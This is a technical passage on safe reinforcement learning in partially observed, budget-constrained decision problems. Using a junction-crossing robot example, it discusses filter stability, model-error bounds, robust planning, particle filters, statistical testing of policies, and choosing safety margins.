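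Even when a single worst-case κ exists, it can greatly understate how quickly beliefs converge. For the van that comes or goes with probability 0.2, the distance between two beliefs can shrink by as little as 6% in one step, so κ is 0.0625. After four steps, that guarantees only that two beliefs that started out certain of opposite states are within 0.77 of each other. If the sensor alternates between "occupied" and "clear", they are within 0.07.

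### Hidden facts that never change

Filter stability fails completely if part of the hidden state never changes. Suppose the van never moves. After ten readings of "occupied" followed by five of "clear", a robot that uses all the readings is 99.8% sure that the van is there. A robot with a window of four sees only the five "clear" readings and gives the van a 0.04% chance of being there. A longer window doesn't remove the problem, because a longer run of earlier readings can always outweigh the readings inside it.

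Relying only on recent readings also causes errors in more ordinary histories. A robot that always uses just its last five readings is misled about the parked van 5.8% of the time, however long it waits, while one that remembers every reading becomes almost certain over time. Many safety problems also involve something hidden that doesn't change, such as an unknown payload or a faulty sensor.

The parked van fails McDonald and Yüksel's condition, as it should, because δ(T) = 0 and the product is 1.6. The version printed by Anjarlekar and colleagues has 1 − δ(O) in place of 2 − δ(O), which gives 0.6 and would wrongly certify the van, so a designer should use the original.

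The 7 × 7 grid also has a permanent hidden fact, because the robot never leaves the goal once it arrives. After enough "goal" readings, a robot with full memory is so sure it has arrived that any fixed number of later "safe" readings will barely change its belief. A robot whose window contains only those "safe" readings believes it is somewhere else. So no κ above zero satisfies the assumption on this grid, even if the beliefs are given several steps to converge instead of one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this experiment. The method still worked reasonably well, presumably because such misleading runs of readings are rare.

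That suggests replacing the worst-case assumption with an average one. An expected budget limits an average, so histories that almost never occur should matter little. Zaccaria and colleagues list a weaker assumption as future work.

### Learned summaries of the history

A fixed-window memory stores every recent detail, useful or not, and drops everything older. An approximate information state is a more general summary of the history that nearly determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. Windows are a special case, but a learned summary could in principle keep a permanent fact while discarding irrelevant recent readings.

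A budget complicates this because the multiplier λ changes during learning. Suppose a network learns to summarise histories by predicting only the penalised reward R − λC. At λ = 1.58, crossing the junction after "occupied" is worth 1 − 1.58 × 0.632 ≈ 0, the same as an action with no reward and no cost, so the network could treat the two situations as one. When λ falls to 1, crossing is worth 0.37 and the other action is still worth 0, so a summary that merged them would lack a distinction the agent needs.

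Khan and Subramanian therefore define their approximate information states independently of the multiplier, so one summary stays valid as λ changes. One natural way to do this is to predict the reward and each cost separately. With one budget, if each prediction is within ε, the reward penalized by λ times the cost is within (1 + λ)ε for any λ. Khan and Subramanian combine these summaries with recurrent neural networks and a primal-dual method for teams of agents that train together and act separately.

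The gap between practice and proof is wider for deep reinforcement learning. Zaccaria and colleagues cite as successful applications *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind and colleagues, 2022) and *PIGDreamer* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), whose world models use privileged information. Their theorem doesn't extend to such methods, because it covers only policies that store separate action probabilities for each window. A neural network shares its parameters across histories, so improving its behaviour after one history can change its behaviour after another. Extending the theorem to these networks would also require a bound on the error of their value estimates.

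Theory for neural networks is starting to appear for POMDPs without budgets. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) studies neural value functions over the same kind of window model. Extending such results to CPOMDPs would require accurate estimates of cost as well as reward, since an error in the cost estimate can make a policy exceed its budget.

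## Do the guarantees survive a wrong model or an approximate belief?

Planners compute their guarantees from a model and usually an exact belief. If either is slightly wrong, the guarantee still holds with an error term added, and the designer can allow for that term by planning with a smaller budget. But the provable error terms are often much larger than the real errors.

Suppose the junction robot's sensor is right 70% of the time and not 80%. The policy that should earn 0.683 always crosses on "clear" and crosses on "occupied" with probability 1/6. The junction is now occupied while the sensor reads "clear" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and occupied while the sensor reads "occupied" with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The real cost is therefore

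0.09 + 0.21/6 = 0.125,

a quarter more than the budget of 0.1. The simpler policy of crossing only on "clear" has a cost of 0.09. It stays within the budget because it had slack to begin with.

### From errors in the model to an error in cost

Let τ be the largest total variation distance between the real and the assumed transition probabilities, over all states and actions, and let ω be the corresponding distance for the observation probabilities. Assume costs lie between 0 and 1 and the initial belief is correct. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks how much probability the real and assumed models still share after each step when the agent sees the state. The same argument works for hidden states.

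1. After the first observation, the two models share at least 1 − ω of their probability over states and observations.
2. The agent chooses its action from the history. It may compute its belief from the wrong model, but it applies the same rule to the same history in both models, so this step loses nothing.
3. Each further transition and observation preserves at least (1 − τ)(1 − ω) of what the models shared before.
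4. The expected cost at any step differs by at most the probability that the models no longer share. Discounting and adding up gives the bound.

|real cost − predicted cost| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ω) / (1 − γ(1 − τ)(1 − ω))

For small errors, this bound is about (ω + γτ)/(1 − γ)², the form of the older "simulation lemma". With γ = 0.95 and ω = 0.1, the older form gives 40, although no policy's cost can exceed 20. The sharper bound gives 13.8.

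Even 13.8 is far too pessimistic for the long run of independent junctions with a budget of 3, where the weaker sensor raises the optimal policy's cost only from 3 to 3.375. The bound is loose here because it also covers problems in which one misreading ruins the rest of the run, which never happens at independent junctions. A designer relying on this bound alone would need to know the sensor's accuracy to within about 0.00075 to guarantee a cost within 0.3 of the prediction. That would take roughly a million labelled readings.

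In other problems, the bound is exact. Suppose the model omits a fault that occurs with probability 0.01 at each step and then adds a cost of 1 at every later step. The predicted cost is 0 and the real cost is 3.19, as the formula gives for τ = 0.01 and ω = 0. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example to prove that their bound can't be improved in general.

The bound can be improved for a particular policy. A lemma in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) adds up the model's errors only over the states that the policy visits in the real world, weighted by how often it visits them. Errors in the model of a corridor the robot never enters therefore don't add to the bound. However, the real visit frequencies are also unknown.

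### Planning for the worst model in a set

A designer who doesn't trust a single model can plan for a set of them, called an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. With a cost budget d, the robust problem is to maximise the reward in the worst model of the set while keeping the cost at or below d in every model.

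The set of possible models can take several forms. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses a finite list of POMDPs and evaluates a policy by its result in the worst one. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) gives each transition probability an interval. It does not need to treat uncertainty in the sensor model separately, because a planner can move that uncertainty into the transitions.

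Suppose the sensor at the junction is between 70% and 90% accurate. The worst case for both reward and cost is 70%, so the planner can solve the problem for that sensor. The robot then always crosses on "clear" and crosses on "occupied" with probability 1/21. If the accuracy is actually 80%, the robot earns 0.638 at a cost of 0.071. Guarding against the weaker sensor therefore lowers its reward by 0.045 compared with planning for 80% accuracy.

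### Does strong duality survive?

The problem becomes harder when reward and cost have different worst-case models. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a duality gap can then appear even if the agent sees the state (*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*).

Their example has two places, A and B. The agent earns 1 for each step in A, and its safety score goes up by 1 for each step in B. When it tries to move from A to B, it succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and from B it always returns to A. The worst case for the reward is that attempts often succeed, and the worst case for the safety score is that they rarely do. With γ = 0.5 and a required score of 0.1, the best policy that looks only at the current place tries to move with probability 0.42 and guarantees a reward of 1.727. The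 dual value is 1.755. (Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, of 21/22, but they require a score of 1, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.22.)

The gap disappears if the agent has memory. Suppose it chooses once, at the start, between trying to move whenever it is in A (probability 0.45) and never trying (probability 0.55). This guarantees a score of 0.1 and a reward of 1.755.

The same reasoning applies to any uncertainty set. In each model, reward and cost are linear in the weights of a mixture policy, so the worst-case reward is concave (a minimum of linear functions) and the worst-case cost is convex (a maximum of linear functions). Strong duality then follows from the Slater condition by ordinary convex optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter version, in which the worst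 model may depend on which policy the agent has drawn.

An agent in a CPOMDP that remembers its whole history can reproduce any such mixture in every model at once, so strong duality still holds for it. But the agent can no longer rely on the belief alone, because the belief differs from model to model, and so do the visit counts used earlier to convert a history policy into a belief policy.

Computing the dual function is also harder. At a fixed multiplier λ, the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the cost, so there is no single POMDP with reward R − λC to solve. Zhang and colleagues show that the usual iterative methods, which pick the best action state by state, fail for general uncertainty sets. They give an efficient method for one special kind of set.

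Ma and colleagues' method uses no multipliers. Like the multiplier-free method for teams described earlier, it switches between improving a safety score and improving the reward, but it uses worst-case values and keeps the best acceptable policy it has found. After T iterations, the shortfall in reward and the violation are both of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. More iterations don't remove that second term, so the guarantee is weaker when the method must protect against larger errors. In a test on a small grid, the method learned a longer, safer path, while a method that did not account for model error took a shortcut that became dangerous once the floor was slippery. Both this guarantee and Zhang and colleagues' are for fully observed problems.

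### When the belief is only a sample

Robots with many or continuous states rarely compute the belief exactly. Many use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a collection of possible states, called particles. After each action, the filter simulates every particle one step forward, weights it by how likely the new observation is from that state, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that particles with negligible weights may disappear during this redrawing.

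This is dangerous if an unlikely state matters a lot. In the parked-van example, the exact belief in a van is 0.0067 after three "clear" readings. If the filter draws 100 particles from that belief, there is a 51% chance that none of them contains a van. If none does, simulating the particles forward can't create one, because the van never moves. After ten further readings of "occupied", the exact belief in a van is 99.99%, but the filter's estimate is still zero.

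In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, Thrun, Langford and Verma propose drawing particles in proportion to probability times risk, where the risk of a state is the extra future cost of losing track of it. If the van state had 50 times the risk of the free state, about a quarter of the particles would contain a van, and losing them all would be practically impossible. A planner that estimates expected cost from these particles must divide each particle's weight by its risk, or it will greatly overestimate the danger.

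One test used data from a robot in a care home, which had to work out where it was after being moved without warning. A simple planner that acted on the robot's most likely position crossed safety boundaries 96.1 times on average with a standard filter and 57.4 times with the new filter. In a simulated rover with rare wheel faults, the standard filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the new one made almost none with 1,000. The rover test used a hand-tuned loss function, so its results probably overstate how well the method works.

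*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) also gives general bounds on particle error. It compares the best values in the true POMDP with those in a version whose states are collections of C weighted particles. For a planning depth D, the probability that they differ by more than a chosen amount is at most of order Cᴰ exp(−tC), where t depends on the problem and the chosen accuracy. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states, but it does depend on how far the observations can shift the belief away from the distribution that produced the particles. For example, if a van has an initial probability of 0.01 and later readings make it almost certain, only about one particle in a hundred is useful.

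*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives a bound that is easier to apply to a budget. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 and the particle estimate of the probability of any cost level at step t is off by at most εₜ. The error in a policy's expected total cost is then at most Σₜ γᵗ εₜ. With γ = 0.95 and εₜ = 0.01 at every step, the bound is 0.2. If the planner instead uses the average cost over the worst tenth of the belief at each step, the bound is ten times as large.

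Neither result rules out the lost van. An error of 0.01 is small compared with a budget of 0.1 but larger than the 0.0067 that the filter dropped. Pariente and Indelman analyse weighted particles without resampling, so their theorem does not cover a filter that resamples for hours. Resampling also duplicates particles, which breaks the independence that Vahs and colleagues need for their safety filter.

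Particle error adds to the other errors. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) separates the loss of a learning agent into errors from the estimated model, the particles, the limited search and a simplification in the planner. This breakdown is useful because adding particles reduces only the particle error.

### Costs the agent never sees

A planner with a full model doesn't need to observe costs, because it computes expected costs from its belief. But if the model is wrong and the real costs are higher than expected, the agent gets no sign of this.

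In the learning algorithm of Zaccaria and colleagues, the agent needs to observe the cost after every step. Otherwise it can't estimate the cost of an action, so it can't compute the penalised values it uses to improve the policy or the excess it uses to update the multiplier. A limit on tail risk that relies on a running total of actual costs also fails if the agent can't observe them.

The best substitute is extra equipment during training, such as an overhead camera at the junction. The camera could record whether each crossing was safe, even if the deployed robot doesn't have one. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* studies a general version of this setup, in which the agent learns the hidden states after each training episode.

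If nobody can ever observe a cost, the remaining option is to assume the worst. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) does this for rewards. Its agent first tries to observe every reward it can, then assigns the rest their lowest possible value. After a finite amount of experience, it provably gets close to the best policy under that assumption. The equivalent for costs is to assume the maximum, which can greatly reduce the reward. A junction robot that had to treat every crossing as a collision could cross only one time in ten, for a reward of 0.1.

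People can also judge whole runs. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) assumes an oracle that identifies which runs went over the limit, and *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns a cost function from feedback that people or an automatic system give between rounds of training. Such labels suit a chance constraint, since it depends only on whether each run failed. But labeling errors carry over into the measured failure rate, so if reviewers miss one failure in five, a measured rate of 0.1 means a true rate of 0.125.

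Comparisons between runs carry less information. Even a perfect ranking of ten runs would be the same whether the worst run had a cost of 2 or 20, although the average cost would differ. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the standard model of preferences misses this difference and so underestimates expected cost, because one accident often leads to more and real costs have a long upper tail. The policy then appears to meet a constraint that it violates. They correct for this by raising the estimated cost of runs labelled unsafe further above the threshold. They prove that this makes the upper tail heavier, which moves the estimate in the right direction, but they don't prove that the resulting average is correct.

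### Testing the finished policy

A designer can avoid most of this theory by testing the policy. Run the finished policy, including its particle filter, for n independent episodes and average the costs. If the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true expected cost exceeds the average by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

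n = ln(20) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01, that is 14,979 episodes. If a policy's average cost over those episodes is 0.09 or less, its true cost is at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. The test works for any algorithm, with or without a convergence proof. It would quickly reveal a junction robot whose training stopped when its policy was to always cross.

The required number of episodes depends on the kind of cost.

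- If an episode can cost up to B, the test needs B² times as many episodes. In the long run of junctions, where B is 20, that is about 60,000 for an accuracy of 0.1.
- If the cost is always 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation needs only about 2,500 episodes where Hoeffding's inequality needs 14,979.
- If no failure occurs at all, 29 episodes are enough to show a failure probability below 0.1, and 2,995 to show one below 0.001.

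An operator concerned with only one run may prefer a bound on the next run's cost. Vahs and colleagues use conformal prediction to get such a bound. After 19 independent test runs, the next run will cost no more than the worst of them with probability at least 95%. Raising that probability to 99% requires 99 test runs. These probabilities are averages over the possible outcomes of both the test runs and the next run.

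All these tests require the designer to fix the policy before the test begins. Suppose a designer tests 20 policies from a training run and keeps one that passes. If all 20 are over budget and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this, but raises the number of episodes needed per policy to about 30,000. To test a mixture policy, the tester must draw a new policy from the mixture for every episode. If the operator will draw once and keep the result, the test should use that one policy.

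A more serious limit is that testing in a simulator bounds only the policy's cost in that simulator. If the simulator models the sensor as 80% accurate, the test will give a cost of 0.1 for the policy whose real cost is 0.125, and running more episodes will only make the wrong figure more precise. To bound the real cost, the designer also needs evidence from the real world to estimate the simulator's error.

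Real trials test everything at once, but telling a collision probability of 0.125 from one of 0.1, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 1,700 episodes and would cause some 200 collisions. Checking the sensor alone is much easier, since about 200 labelled readings from a stationary robot can distinguish an accuracy of 70% from one of 80%. Such checks catch only the errors that somebody thought to look for, so they can supplement real trials but not replace them.

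### Choosing the margin, and what it costs

With a safety margin m, the planner uses the budget d − m. At the junction, a margin of 0.025, the amount by which the weaker sensor took the policy over budget, is slightly too small. A smaller budget makes the robot cross less often on "occupied", so it depends more on the sensor and its error grows when the sensor is worse than expected. A margin of 0.03 is enough, because that is the largest error for any policy that crosses more often on "clear" than on "occupied".

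| Margin | Planned budget | Reward if the sensor is 80% accurate | Cost if it is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.683 | 0.125 |
| 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.644 | 0.103 |
| 0.03 | 0.070 | 0.636 | 0.099 |
| 0.04 | 0.060 | 0.620 | 0.090 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.517 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the margin that the general bound would require. That margin makes the robot useless, so it is better to calculate the error for the specific problem wherever possible.

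The multipliers found earlier imply that extra margin lowers the policy's value more than six times as fast once the planned budget falls below 0.06. A margin of 0.04 is therefore sensible. It lowers the value only slightly more than a margin of 0.03 does, tolerates any accuracy above two thirds, and leaves a deterministic policy that an operator can explain.

A designer can also limit the price before planning. Let π̃ be a policy with a Slater margin of ξ. Mixing it into the optimal policy with weight m/ξ lowers the cost to d − m or less, so the lost reward is at most

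(m/ξ) · (p\* − V_R(π̃)).

For m = 0.03 and the policy that crosses only on "clear", this is 0.75 × 0.063 ≈ 0.047, which is the exact loss. If m is larger than the margin of even the safest policy, no policy meets the reduced budget, and the designer needs a better model or sensor.

The margin also has to be large enough for the policy to pass the test. A policy with a true cost of exactly 0.1 will almost never average as low as 0.09 over 14,979 episodes, so a planner that uses the whole budget produces policies that almost always fail. A policy with a true cost of 0.086 passes about 96% of the time. If the test takes place in a simulator, the margin must also include the allowance for model error. More simulated episodes shrink the statistical part of the margin, but only better data about the real world can shrink the allowance for model error.
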